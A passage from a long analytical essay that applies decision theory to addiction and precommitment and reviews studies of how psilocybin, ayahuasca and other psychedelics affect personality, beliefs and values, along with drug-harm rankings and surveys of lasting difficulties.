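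In a simplified example of the model, a person chooses in each period whether to use, and the only past use that matters is in the previous period.

| | Didn't use last time | Used last time |
|---|---|---|
| Uses now | 2 | −1 |
| Doesn't use now | 0 | −4 |

The second use is less pleasant than the first, but the advantage of using over not using has risen from 2 to 3. Suppose also that each period counts γ times as much as the one before it. Someone who starts and never stops gets 2 − γ/(1 − γ). If γ is below two thirds, this is positive, so they start. If γ is above three quarters, they never start, and if they were already dependent they would stop at once, because one period at −4 is better than an endless series at −1.

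A person whose γ lies between these limits would never choose to start but would continue if already dependent. Becker and Murphy similarly argue that a temporary event can addict someone permanently. For example, some American soldiers took up drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most of those who became addicted quit after returning home, but many did not.

The model's most distinctive prediction is that a future price rise can stop someone from starting today. Suppose γ is 0.6, so that starting is worth 0.5. The government announces a tax that will reduce the utility of each use by 0.5 from the next period onwards. Continuing will then give a utility of −1.5 a period, and starting today is worth 2 − 0.6 × 3.75 = −0.25. The person doesn't start, although today's price hasn't changed. Someone who looked only at the present would start with or without the announcement.

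Becker and Murphy also predict that people respond more to a lasting price change than to a brief one, and that they end strong addictions abruptly. Because past use encourages further use, they expect most people to use either none or a lot of a highly addictive good, as seems to be true of cigarettes.

Some evidence suggests that smokers look ahead. Estimates based on the model imply that a lasting 10 per cent rise in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 6 per cent in the long run. Becker and Murphy cite another estimate that, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, the health news had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent. The smoking rate among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, even though smoking-related diseases were decades away for them.

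These findings count against the view that smokers ignore the future, but people differ in how far they look ahead. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, which tested the model on cigarette demand, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others. Responding to prices also doesn't show that someone is carrying out the best plan by their own standards, since even a smoker who wishes they could stop will buy fewer cigarettes when the price doubles.

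### Finding out whether one is prone

In Becker and Murphy's basic model, people know what the good will do to them, so an addict has made no mistake to regret. In the model in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995), the good harms some people more than others, and nobody knows beforehand how badly it will affect them. People start with a belief about their own risk and update it by using the good. Each choice is the best one given what the person believes at the time, but those who become addicted regret their earlier choices and their earlier estimate of the risk.

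Applied to the example with utilities of 3, 2 and 0, the idea gives a simple rule. Suppose a person has a probability p of being prone to addiction. If prone, they become addicted and get 0. Otherwise they stop easily and get 3. Trying the drug is better than abstaining if

3(1 − p) > 2,

which means that p must be below one third.

Orphanides and Zervos find that, among people prone to addiction, those who believe "it could not happen to them" are the most likely to be drawn into a harmful one. Suppose a man puts p, his probability of being prone, at 0.1, although half of the people with his family history turn out to be prone. He expects 2.7 from trying, but people like him get 1.5 on average, less than the 2 they would have got by abstaining. His decision follows correctly from his credence, so he needs a better estimate of p.

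The limit rises if addiction comes with some warning. Suppose half of prone people notice a craving early enough to stop, and that this outcome is worth 1. Trying is then worth 3 − 2.5p, and p can be as high as 0.4. If there is no warning and addiction is worth −20 rather than the example's 0, the limit falls to 1 in 23.

### How often first use leads to dependence

In 1994 James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler used a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate how many people who had used a drug had ever been dependent on it. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a later American survey to estimate the lifetime probability of becoming dependent after first use.

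| Substance | Users who had been dependent by the time of the survey (1994) | Estimated lifetime probability after first use (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |
| Psychedelics | 5% | Not estimated |

The two columns differ partly because some people who were not yet dependent when surveyed would become dependent later. This makes the largest difference for nicotine. Later reviews broadly agree with the table. In 2018 Max Birge and colleagues pooled several surveys and estimated that 69 per cent of people who try a cigarette go on to smoke daily, at least temporarily, though daily smoking is not quite the same as dependence. In 2020 Janni Leung and colleagues estimated that about 13 per cent of cannabis users are dependent.

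With the utilities of 3, 2 and 0 assumed earlier, a person with an average risk should therefore refuse the first cigarette, while none of the other drugs exceeds the risk limit of one third. This does not make heroin worth trying, because heroin addiction can be far worse relative to abstaining than the example supposes. If addiction has a utility of −20, heroin's 23 per cent risk is about five times the new limit.

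The figures fit Orphanides and Zervos's assumption that people differ in how prone they are to addiction, since most people who try these drugs, apart from nicotine, never become dependent. But someone may take years to learn whether they are prone. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues found that half of all cases of dependence appeared within about 4 years of first use for cocaine, 5 for cannabis, 13 for alcohol and 27 for nicotine. A person who has drunk moderately for three years has therefore learned little about whether they are prone to alcohol dependence.

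Psychedelics carry the lowest risk in the table. The estimate is more than thirty years old, and surveys often group classic psychedelics with drugs such as MDMA or PCP, which act differently. A low figure is still plausible, because people who take LSD or psilocybin every day build up tolerance within days and soon feel little effect. Researchers also have not established a withdrawal syndrome that would push users to take more. Someone considering psilocybin has much less reason to worry about craving it than about its other lasting effects and harms.

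### The objection from self-control

The addicts in Becker and Murphy's model and in Orphanides and Zervos's model carry out their own best plans. Neither has any reason to pay to lose an option, because they would take it only if it was worth taking. Yet some drinkers take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink alcohol, and some gamblers ask casinos to bar them. Yuengert grants that the rational addiction model has had modest success but argues that it fails to explain why addicts, and people who fear becoming addicts, deliberately reduce their own choices. Models of a self in conflict explain this more easily and, unlike rational addiction models, offer a reason to limit access to addictive goods.

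Becker and Murphy discuss the objection that the addicts in their model ought to be happy. They reply that people often become addicted because something, such as a death or a divorce, has already made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier without the drug. This may be true of many addicts, but it doesn't explain why someone would buy disulfiram.

A common explanation is that people give extra weight to rewards that are close in time. Suppose a person discounts a reward by dividing its value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Before discounting, a cigarette in ten days is worth 5, and feeling healthier two days after that is worth 8. Today the cigarette counts for 5/11, or about 0.45, and feeling healthier for 8/13, or about 0.62, so the person plans not to smoke. When the tenth day comes, the cigarette counts for 5 and feeling healthier for only 8/3, or about 2.7,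 so they smoke.

The psychologist George Ainslie, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks that reversals like this support addictive habits even when no craving is irresistible. The smoker may plan not to have each cigarette, smoke it anyway and regret it afterwards. The drug need not have altered any values, because the preference reverses as the cigarette comes closer. Such a smoker could maximise expected utility at every moment and still defeat their own plans, because their utility function shifts from day to day.

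In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for habits and self-control problems in a randomised experiment on social media. When they temporarily paid people to use it less, the reduction outlasted the payments. This supports the idea that past use increases present use, as in Becker and Murphy's model. Use also fell substantially when people could set limits on their own future screen time, which suggests self-control problems, since someone without them would not need a limit. The researchers also found evidence that people largely ignored habit formation and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. They estimated that these problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

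Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users. But the 31 per cent figure depends on their economic model and can't be applied to heroin or alcohol. The experiment also suggests that some users don't think about addiction at all, a mistake that Orphanides and Zervos's model leaves out. People in that model know that the good may be addictive and are unsure only whether they are prone to addiction.

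### Ulysses and the mast

The best-known case of precommitment comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the sirens, whose singing makes sailors want to stay with them. He wants to hear the song and still get home, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. He also blocks their ears with wax so that they can't be tempted.

Ulysses therefore has the experience and the changed wish that comes with it, but he has removed his power to act on that wish. Hammond describes this as finding an option that was not in the original problem. The crew get roughly what the sophisticated abstainer gets, since they reach home without hearing anything. If hearing the song and sailing home freely is worth 3 to Ulysses, and the ropes and humiliation reduce that by 0.5, he gets 2.5 while his crew get 2.

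The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports a dispute about whether Ulysses is fully rational. Given what he knows about himself, he chooses well when he has himself tied to the mast. Some philosophers still fault his conduct over the whole voyage, because he would have done better to sail past unbound and continue home. That criticism is fair as a description of an ideal, but it doesn't help someone who knows they would stay with the sirens.

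A weaker kind of binding leaves the option open but attaches a penalty to it. A person who keeps spending their savings can join a pension scheme that charges them for early withdrawals, or promise a friend to save a fixed sum. Like Gandhi's oath, a penalty works only if the later self still cares about it. A smoker who has promised a friend £50 for every cigarette will keep smoking if each cigarette comes to seem worth £60.

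How much trouble binding is worth depends on the risk of addiction. In the example where a person has a probability p of being prone to it, trying the drug freely is worth 3(1 − p), so being bound adds 3p. At the survey's figure of 5 per cent for psychedelics, protection against dependence is worth at most 0.15, which justifies buying only a single dose but not much more trouble. At the 21 per cent for cocaine, protection is worth up to 0.63.

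The binding must also be reliable, so hiding one's cigarettes in a drawer is not enough. If the binding holds with probability h and the person otherwise becomes addicted, it is better than abstaining only if 3h − k is above 2. If k, the utility lost by binding, is 0.4, then h must be above 0.8.

### When binding works and when it fails

Binding works best against a change that soon passes. The song affects Ulysses only while he can hear it, so his crew have to resist him only briefly, and afterwards he will be glad that they did. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that a rational planner should consider how they will view the plan once it is complete, and Ulysses passes that test easily. So does a person who gives a friend their car keys, phone and bank card before taking psilocybin. The person may demand these back a few hours later, but by the next morning will probably be glad that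 the friend refused.

The choice of helper matters as much as the restraint. A helper must be willing to refuse a friend who is begging or angry, and must not share the temptation, which is why Ulysses' crew needed wax in their ears. But the helper must also be able to judge when to give way. If the ship catches fire, a good crew unties Ulysses even though his instructions make no exception for fires. Similarly, a sitter who has promised not to let someone leave the room should break the promise if that person has chest pains.

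A lasting change is much harder to deal with. Suppose a man asks his sister to stop him from giving away his savings after a religious retreat. She can reasonably hold on to his chequebook for a month. But if he still wants to give the money away five years later, he won't return to his old self and thank her. Judged by his original utility function, the arrangement may still be working as he intended. But she now has to obstruct a sober adult indefinitely for the sake of wishes that nobody still holds, and she may reasonably decide to stop.

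His later objection may also reflect something he has learned, such as that he has more money than he needs or that the charity does more good than he thought. Suppose that his original utility function assigns 3 to keeping his savings locked away. By the same function, leaving himself free is worth 5 if his later wish comes from learning and 0 if it comes from a distortion. He should then leave himself free if he thinks the probability of learning is above 0.6. Someone about to try heroin, unlike someone about to spend a year in a monastery, has good reason to put that probability close to zero, because a craving for heroin is little evidence of whether more heroin would serve their earlier goals.

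When the probability is hard to judge, a person can bind themselves for a limited time. The man could arrange for his savings to be locked for six months. A passing enthusiasm will probably have faded by then, and if his wish is a considered one, it is likely to survive and he will only have had to wait. This is poor protection against addiction, since a craving can easily outlast six months if he keeps using the drug. To guard against addiction, he would do better to ask his sister to make sure he can't get any more of the drug, and to agree with her beforehand what evidence would persuade her that he has changed his mind for a good reason.

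## What psychedelics measurably do to beliefs, personality and values

How carefully a person should protect their values from a drug depends on how likely the drug is to change those values, and by how much. In the earlier example, pwno valued feeling more cheerful at 2 and a project at 20, so he should refuse psilocybin if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of making him give up the project. Researchers have measured changes in personality, beliefs and stated values, which are indirect evidence about such chances, but no study described here measured one directly.

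### The early studies at Johns Hopkins

The survey that pwno quoted came from Johns Hopkins University, where Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave psilocybin to healthy volunteers. In 2006 they reported that the drug could cause mystical-type experiences with lasting personal and spiritual significance. People who have such experiences typically describe feeling united with everything and outside time and space. In the 14-month follow-up, published in 2008, volunteers whose sessions had been more mystical tended to still find more meaning in them.

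In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues, from the same group, reported that mystical experiences on psilocybin increased openness, the "Big Five" personality trait that covers curiosity, imagination and receptivity to new experiences. Psychologists often regard the Big Five traits as fairly stable, so a change after taking a drug would be notable. A person who becomes more open might also accept the next mind-altering experience more readily, much as each of Gandhi's pills made the next one easier to take.

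Later estimates of the effect vary widely. *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany* (Volkmann, Seitz and colleagues, 2026) cites trials and meta-analyses in which openness rose by 0.25 to 0.85 standard deviations. The smallest rise would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 60th percentile, and the largest would take them to about the 80th.

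### Values and personality in a placebo-controlled trial

*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial at King's College London. The trial randomly assigned 89 healthy people to take capsules containing 25 mg of psilocybin (30 people), 10 mg of psilocybin (30) or a placebo (29). COMPASS Pathways, which makes the psilocybin, paid for the trial.

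Participants filled in a personality questionnaire before the session and again on days 8 and 85. On both later days they also completed the Life Changes Inventory, which psychologists use mainly with people who have had near-death experiences. For each of its 50 items, participants rated how much a value or attitude had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased).

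By day 85 the average rating was 0.10 in the placebo group, 0.49 in the 10 mg group and 0.47 in the 25 mg group, so the differences from placebo were 0.39 and 0.37. A difference of 0.37 is equivalent to the 25 mg group rating 18 or 19 of the 50 items one step higher than the placebo group. The change was larger in some areas than in others.

| Area, at day 85 | 10 mg minus placebo | 25 mg minus placebo | Statistically clear? |
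|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of life | 0.63 | 0.52 | Both doses |
| Self-acceptance | 0.51 | 0.52 | Both doses |
| Concern for others | 0.38 | 0.51 | Both doses |
| Spirituality | 0.40 | 0.37 | Both doses |
| Quest for meaning or purpose | 0.39 | 0.35 | Both doses |
| Appreciation of death | 0.18 | 0.22 | Neither |
| Concern with social and planetary values | 0.13 | 0.13 | Neither |
| Religiousness | −0.04 | 0.03 | Neither |
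| Concern with worldly achievement | −0.25 | −0.10 | 10 mg only |

The figures for religiousness are somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that a psychedelic would make them devout. People who want to protect an ambitious career have slightly more reason to worry, because concern with worldly achievement fell, though only by a small amount.

None of the Big Five traits differed between the psilocybin and placebo groups at either time. Neuroticism rose by about 2.1 points in the 10 mg group by day 85, but it also rose by about 1.8 points in the placebo group. Without that comparison, the rise might have looked like harm from the drug. Conscientiousness fell most in the placebo group. The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. More than a third of the participants had also taken psilocybin before, unlike the volunteers in earlier studies that found a rise in openness, so their personalities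 may already have changed.

The results for values are harder to interpret. Participants reported their own change from memory, and nobody had measured their values with the inventory before the session. Psilocybin has obvious effects, so most participants could probably tell whether they had taken it. Those who believed that psychedelics make people more loving may have reported becoming more loving because of that belief.

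The trial partly tests this suspicion. Before and after the session, participants completed standard questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility, which overlap with some of the inventory's items on concern for others. On the inventory, people who took psilocybin were more likely than the placebo group to say they had come to care more about others. But on both questionnaires, which asked them only to describe themselves at the time, their answers changed no more than the placebo group's. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues accept that this casts doubt on the inventory as a measure of change.

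The lower dose, 10 mg, also produced as much reported change as the higher one. We would expect this if people were responding to the knowledge that they had taken a psychedelic, though 10 mg may be enough for the full effect.

People who felt more euphoria and unity during the session reported more change afterwards, with a correlation of 0.51 at day 8 and 0.31 at day 85. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues conclude that such feelings are partly responsible for the changes in values. They may be, but participants who had these feelings strongly would also have been surer that they had received the drug rather than the starch placebo, which could have affected the changes they reported.

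### First-time users in Berlin

Few people who take psychedelics do so under supervision in a hospital. Volkmann and colleagues studied unsupervised use among students at Berlin universities. Of the 9,351 students who completed a first survey, 1,443 answered a second one a year later. Of these, 102 had tried LSD, psilocybin or DMT for the first time between the two surveys, and 1,066 had never taken any of them.

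Compared with the never-users, the first-time users became more open by 0.19 standard deviations and less conscientious by 0.20, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, psychiatric diagnosis and earlier drug use. Shifts of this size would move an average person to about the 58th percentile for openness and the 42nd for conscientiousness. Both results are uncertain, because the researchers tested five traits and so had five chances of finding a difference by luck. After they corrected for this, neither result was statistically significant.

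Even if the shifts are real, the drugs may not have caused them. The typical first-time user had tried three substances at the start of the year and six at the end, while the typical never-user had tried two at both times. Someone who tried three new drugs in a year probably changed their life in other ways too. They may also have become more open first and tried LSD as a result.

Volkmann and colleagues also compared the first-time users with students who had started taking some other illicit drug, to check whether the differences were specific to psychedelics. The differences almost disappeared, at 0.08 for openness and −0.02 for conscientiousness. But this comparison group had only 24 people, so the true difference in openness could plausibly be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.61. The study therefore can't establish whether psychedelics affect personality differently from other drugs.

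Among the 20 or so first-time users with a psychiatric diagnosis, neuroticism fell by about one standard deviation more than the other groups' results would predict. The researchers found this by exploring several subgroups, so it needs confirmation. If the result holds up, this larger drop occurred in the people who had the most to gain from becoming calmer.

### What other people notice

All these measurements rely on people's descriptions of themselves. *Examining changes in personality following shamanic ceremonial use of ayahuasca* (Weiss, Miller and colleagues, 2021) also used personality ratings from people who knew the participants. Participants attended an average of 4.4 ayahuasca ceremonies at three retreat centres in South and Central America. Before the retreat, shortly after it and three months later, 256 of them rated their own personality. For 110 participants, one to three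 acquaintances also gave ratings before the retreat and three months after it.

| Trait | Change in self-ratings after three months | Change in acquaintances' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.53 | −0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.28 | No clear change reported |
| Extraversion | +0.26 | No clear change reported |
| Agreeableness | +0.20 | No clear change reported |
| Openness | +0.08 | +0.13 |

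The figures are in standard deviations. Acquaintances confirmed most of the fall in neuroticism and the slight rise in openness, but not the other improvements participants reported. Caporuscio writes, without naming the study, that friends and family did not confirm the glowing self-reports of people at an ayahuasca retreat. If Caporuscio means this study, that description is too negative, because acquaintances also saw the largest change.

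Expectations explain part of the results. Participants who hoped to become less neurotic changed more, as did those who scored high on suggestibility. But neuroticism also fell among people who had not expected it to, according to both their own ratings and their acquaintances' ratings. By contrast, people who had not expected to become more conscientious showed no clear gain in conscientiousness after three months.

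The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from ayahuasca. The visitors also had more than a week away from work, the company of other guests, and daily conversations about their problems. The centres offered other treatments, including tobacco snuff, frog venom and a cactus that contains mescaline. Acquaintances may have known about the retreat and expected it to help. The researchers say that simply attending a therapeutic retreat in a foreign country might be enough to change someone's personality.

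### Beliefs about mind and reality

A person may return from a psychedelic retreat with the same temperament but a different view of the universe. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people before a psychedelic ceremony they planned to attend, then four weeks and six months after it. Respondents rated how far they agreed, for example, that the mind is just a property of the brain, or that there is another realm beyond the physical world.

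On average, respondents moved away from physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical, and the shift was still present at six months. It was larger among first-time users of psychedelics. Respondents also became more fatalistic at four weeks, but this had faded by six months except among first-time users. Although 866 people took part in the survey, the main comparisons over time include only about 122, and those who kept answering may have been the ones who found the ceremony most important.

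The drug may not have determined the direction of the shift. The shift was larger in people who had felt emotionally in tune with the group, and this link depended on how much they tended to conform to their peers. Someone who drinks ayahuasca among people who believe in spirits may pick up the belief from them. Timmermann and colleagues did not measure what others at the ceremonies believed, so they could not test this directly.

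The researchers also looked for the same shift in a depression trial, in which 30 patients received psilocybin therapy and 29 took the antidepressant escitalopram. Only the psilocybin group moved away from physicalism over six weeks. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.041 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is suggestive, but it is weaker support than the researchers imply when they say the finding "replicated".

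PsyPost's *Study suggests belief-changing psychedelic experiences tend to increase the attribution of consciousness* (2022) describes how Sandeep Nayak and colleagues surveyed people who said a psychedelic experience had changed their beliefs. Respondents had become more inclined to attribute consciousness to various things, but their belief in free will and in superstitions, such as the number 13 being unlucky, had not changed. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes* reports other beliefs that grew stronger, including that the universe is conscious, that rocks can have experiences and that everyday events have hidden meanings. Nayak told PsyPost that this kind of survey cannot show how likely such changes are.

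To find out whether psychedelics change beliefs, researchers have to recruit people before they take the drug. For *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, Nayak, White and colleagues (2024) recruited 657 people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. Afterwards, participants attributed more of a mind to living and non-living things, such as plants and rocks. But their views on questions such as whether mind and body are separate changed little or not at all, and the proportions of believers, agnostics and non-believers stayed about the same.

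PsyPost's *Psilocybin boosts mind perception but doesn't reduce atheism* points out that this study also had no control group. That is a bigger problem for the increase in mind perception than for the lack of religious change. The missing control group could have hidden many conversions only if the participants had been about to lose their faith anyway.

Nayak and colleagues' results conflict with those of Timmermann and colleagues, and nobody has yet explained why. The two groups used different questions and recruited different people, and a guided ceremony puts more social pressure on beliefs than some other settings do. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, a 2024 commentary, says the newer study suggests that the problem may be less pressing than it seemed, but accepts that such changes do happen.

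Psychedelics may convert some atheists even if the total number of believers hardly changes. *Psychedelics, atheism, and naturalism* (Letheby 2022) discusses two studies that seem to show psychedelics converting atheists to belief in God. Wayne Glausser had argued that discussions of these studies were misleading, but Letheby thinks the studies are stronger evidence than Glausser allows. If one atheist in a hundred converted and a few believers lost their faith, studies that find conversions and studies that find little overall change could both be right. An atheist deciding whether to take psilocybin would then face a small chance of conversion.

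The highest figures come from the people most strongly selected for having changed. In *Learning from boundlessness*, the survey behind the positive, mixed and negative verdicts used earlier, 65 of 90 users (72 per cent) reported a shift in their metaphysical beliefs. But the survey had advertised for people with "significant and long-lasting changes", so the figure does not measure how common such shifts are among users in general. Even among these respondents, 59 said that some of their trips had not been transformative.

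### Changed values, beliefs, moods and self-descriptions

It is hard to tell from survey answers what psychedelics have changed in a person. One commenter on a survey of psychedelic use among readers of a rationalist blog took the results to mean that psychedelics had made 24 per cent of users more religious. This worried the commenter because most respondents were also happy with how their personality had changed, and the drug might have caused their approval as well as the change.

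Others replied that "more religious" could mean several things. One respondent might have come to believe in God. Another might still be an atheist but have a new feeling that everything is sacred, and think that "spiritual" now describes them better. A third might have learned what other people find appealing about prayer, after being unable to imagine why anyone prays. Only the first has changed their mind about what exists, and all three could still have the same utility function as before.

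The same applies to mind perception. Suppose a gardener wants to avoid hurting anything that can feel, and stops pruning her roses after taking psilocybin because she now thinks they can feel. Her behaviour has changed, but her utility function still gives suffering the same weight. If her new belief is false, she has been misled and needs better evidence about roses.

Lower neuroticism is mostly a change of mood and ability, like the effect of Drug A in the LessWrong thread. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues mention interviews in which almost half of a group of patients treated with psilocybin for depression reported major lifestyle changes, such as to diet, smoking or drinking. Many depressed people already want to eat better and drink less, so this is weak evidence that the patients acquired new values.

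The Life Changes Inventory comes closer to measuring values. But a participant who reports caring more about life, other people, meaning and themselves may simply have doubled their utility function, which would leave their choices unchanged. A change in values would affect their choices only if it made them willing to give up more of one thing for another. The best sign in the trial that some participants changed in this way is that concern with worldly achievement fell while concern for others rose.

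How people describe themselves is the easiest of these to change. Caporuscio sees a pattern of people reporting radical shifts in their values, then returning to their old behaviour within weeks. That would be good news for a maximiser trying to protect its present goals, but not for a selfish man who took the drug to become generous.

These studies give little reason to expect that a single dose will reverse a typical person's goals. They are much less informative about modest shifts in priorities and rare people who change drastically.

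### What a study would need

To detect a changed utility function, a study would have to measure which trade-offs people would accept before and after taking the drug. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory suggests doing this with gambles. Suppose a participant ranks finishing a project first, ten strangers having their sight restored second, and neither happening third. The researcher sets the utility of finishing the project at 1 and of neither happening at 0. She then asks what chance of finishing the project, with neither happening otherwise, would be exactly as good as the strangers having their sight restored for certain. If the participant says 0.4, restoring the strangers' sight has a utility of 0.4.

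If the participant's answer has risen from 0.4 to 0.7 three months after taking psilocybin, they now value strangers' sight more relative to the project. If the answer is still 0.4, these priorities have not changed, even if the participant says that everything now matters more.

The researcher must keep participants' beliefs from affecting their answers. Suppose a participant thinks a donation has a 20 per cent chance of restoring the strangers' sight, so that donating is worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If another guest at the retreat persuades them that the chance is 60 per cent, donating is worth 0.24, and they may give much more even though their utility function hasn't changed. So the question has to state the outcome as certain, and the researcher should ask separately what participants believe about charities.

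To rule out the effect of passing moods, she should repeat the questions over a year or more and compare psilocybin with another treatment that makes people feel better. To reduce the influence of expectations, she could give the control group a different psychoactive drug or a dose of psilocybin well below 10 mg, as Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues suggest. Some of the choices should involve participants' own money and time, since it is easy to be generous in a questionnaire, and people who live with the participants should report how they actually behave.

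The average could stay at 0.4 even if everyone changed, for example if half of the participants went from 0.4 to 0.7 and the other half from 0.4 to 0.1. The researcher should therefore also compare the spread of individual changes in the two groups. Some spread will appear even with a placebo, because people don't answer such questions the same way twice.

Drastic changes may also be too rare to show up in a small trial. If none of the 60 people who take psilocybin in a trial abandon an important project, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. That would be low enough for pwno, whose limit was 10 per cent, if the participants were like him. If he valued his project at 200 instead of 20, his limit would be 1 per cent, and the trial would need about 300 participants without a single case.

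## Weighing the benefits and harms of a drug

Even if pwno knew his chance of abandoning the project was below 10 per cent, he would still have to weigh that risk against everything else psilocybin might do to him. Other people have tried to add up the harms and benefits of drugs, usually to argue about laws or how to do good. Each of their methods leaves out something a person needs to know when deciding whether to take a drug.

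### Ecstasy and horse riding

In *Equasy*, David Nutt (2009), a psychiatrist who was then advising the British government on drugs, compared the harms of horse riding with those of ecstasy (MDMA). Writing in a psychopharmacology journal, he presented riding as a dangerous addiction called "equasy". He had seen a woman in her early thirties whom it had left with permanent brain damage. She had become irritable and impulsive, could no longer feel pleasure, and was unlikely ever to work again. Nutt wrote that riding kills about ten people a year in Britain and causes a serious adverse event about once in every 350 exposures, compared with about once in every 10,000 for ecstasy (reprinted by the drug-reform network ENCOD, 2009). By this measure, riding is nearly 30 times as dangerous per exposure as ecstasy.

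Nutt asked why the law tolerates horse riding but punishes taking ecstasy. His comparison is good evidence that the law is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that taking ecstasy is a good idea, since a reader who accepts the figures could just as well give up riding. He also counts risk per exposure, while people care about their total risk. If every ride is equally risky, someone who rides 50 times a year has a 13 per cent annual chance of a serious event. The comparison leaves out how much people enjoy either activity, and a count of sudden accidents would miss any harm that builds up slowly.

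Nutt's patient suffered a change of personality, so even horse riding carries some risk of changing what a person wants. Someone who refuses psilocybin solely to protect their values should ask whether they take similar risks elsewhere without noticing.

### Ranking drugs by the harm they do

In 2010 Nutt and colleagues ranked drugs by multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for combining expert judgements. A panel lists the kinds of harm drugs do. For each kind, the worst drug scores 100 and the others score in proportion. The panel then weights each kind of harm by how much it matters and adds up the weighted scores. If deaths had a weight of 20 per cent and damage to families 10 per cent, a drug that scored 50 for deaths and 30 for damage to families would get 10 + 3 = 13 points from these two harms.

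For the Canadian version, *Drug harms in Canada* (Crépault, Russell and colleagues, 2026), 20 experts scored 16 drugs on 16 kinds of harm. Alcohol scored highest with 79 points, followed by tobacco with 45, illicitly produced opioids with 33, cocaine and methamphetamine with 19 each, and cannabis with 15. LSD and psilocybin mushrooms scored below all of these. A recent American ranking put only fentanyl, methamphetamine, crack and heroin above alcohol, according to *Aggregate Harms Associated With Use of Alcohol, Tobacco Far Outweigh Cannabis-Related Risks* (2026), a summary by NORML, which campaigns for legal cannabis.

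The Canadian scores measure the harm a drug does to the whole population, so they depend on how many people use it. Suppose a thousand people use drug A and each suffers 1 unit of harm, while ten people use drug B and each suffers 50. Drug A does twice as much harm in total, but anyone choosing between the two should prefer drug A. Crépault and colleagues warn that low scores reflect both lower risk and less common use.

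Earlier panels mostly scored harm to users without counting how many users there were, which is closer to what an individual needs. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (Näslund, Ott and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these rankings, from Britain, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand. In each of the latest four, hallucinogens such as LSD and psilocybin mushrooms were among the three least harmful substances. But the same senior author took part in all five studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

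These rankings exclude benefits by design. They also describe an average user, and the panel's weights may differ from those in a particular person's utility function. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* (2022) reports German surveys that covered benefits as well as harms. Drug users placed no substance in the category of strong harm and little benefit. This is limited reassurance, because people who get little from a drug tend to stop taking it.

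### Whether psychedelics make people more effective

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In 2019 Milan Griffes offered cash prizes on the Effective Altruism Forum for the best arguments against making psychedelics one of the movement's priorities. He thought psychedelics might treat mental illness and also increase the number of people who are both capable and well-intentioned. Critics doubted that the evidence was strong enough.

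The evidence is still weak. The King's College London trial gave only doubtful signs that psilocybin makes people care more about others. As for ability, *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* (Kéri, 2026), a review of 84 reports, describes two recent double-blind studies of microdosing (taking very small doses several times a week). Neither found a reliable improvement in memory, cognitive control or creativity. A full dose might still help, most plausibly by relieving a depression that stops someone from working.

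The debate also confuses the movement's point of view with the drug user's. If a drug makes an indifferent banker generous, the movement gains a donor, but the change may be a loss by the banker's present utility function. Someone who already works for a good cause can't gain much from better intentions, and may lose the good ones they have. Judging the drug only by its effect on their work would also leave out their own happiness, which most people value for its own sake.

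### How often difficulties last

Two recent surveys of lasting difficulties after psychedelic use produced very different results. *Difficulties following naturalistic psychedelic use and associations with adverse childhood experiences* (Olofsson, Osika and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 3,168 Americans aged 18 to 50 who had used a psychedelic. They had been recruited for a paid survey whose advertisement didn't mention psychedelics. *Extended difficulties after psychedelic experiences* (Robinson, Luke and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 6,476 people in many countries who had chosen to take part in a survey about psychedelics.

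| Difficulties at any time in the person's life | Olofsson and colleagues | Robinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lasted more than a day | 6.4% | 48.3% |
| Lasted over a month and disrupted daily life | 2.2% | 8% |
| Lasted more than a year | 1.3% | 9.9% |

The gap is partly due to the surveys asking different questions. Olofsson and colleagues asked about significant distress or impairment. Robinson and colleagues offered a list of eleven difficulties, including disappointment with events after the experience, and counted even mild ones in the first and last rows. Someone who felt flat for two days would be included in Robinson and colleagues' 48.3 per cent but probably not in Olofsson and colleagues' 6.4 per cent. Where both surveys required some disruption, the gap narrows from about sevenfold to less than fourfold. Robinson and colleagues also asked about drugs such as MDMA and ketamine,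 which aren't classic psychedelics.

These lifetime percentages don't give the risk of a single dose, because many users had taken psychedelics more than once. If everyone in the first survey had taken ten doses of equal risk, for example, a lifetime rate of 1.3 per cent would mean about 0.13 per cent per dose.

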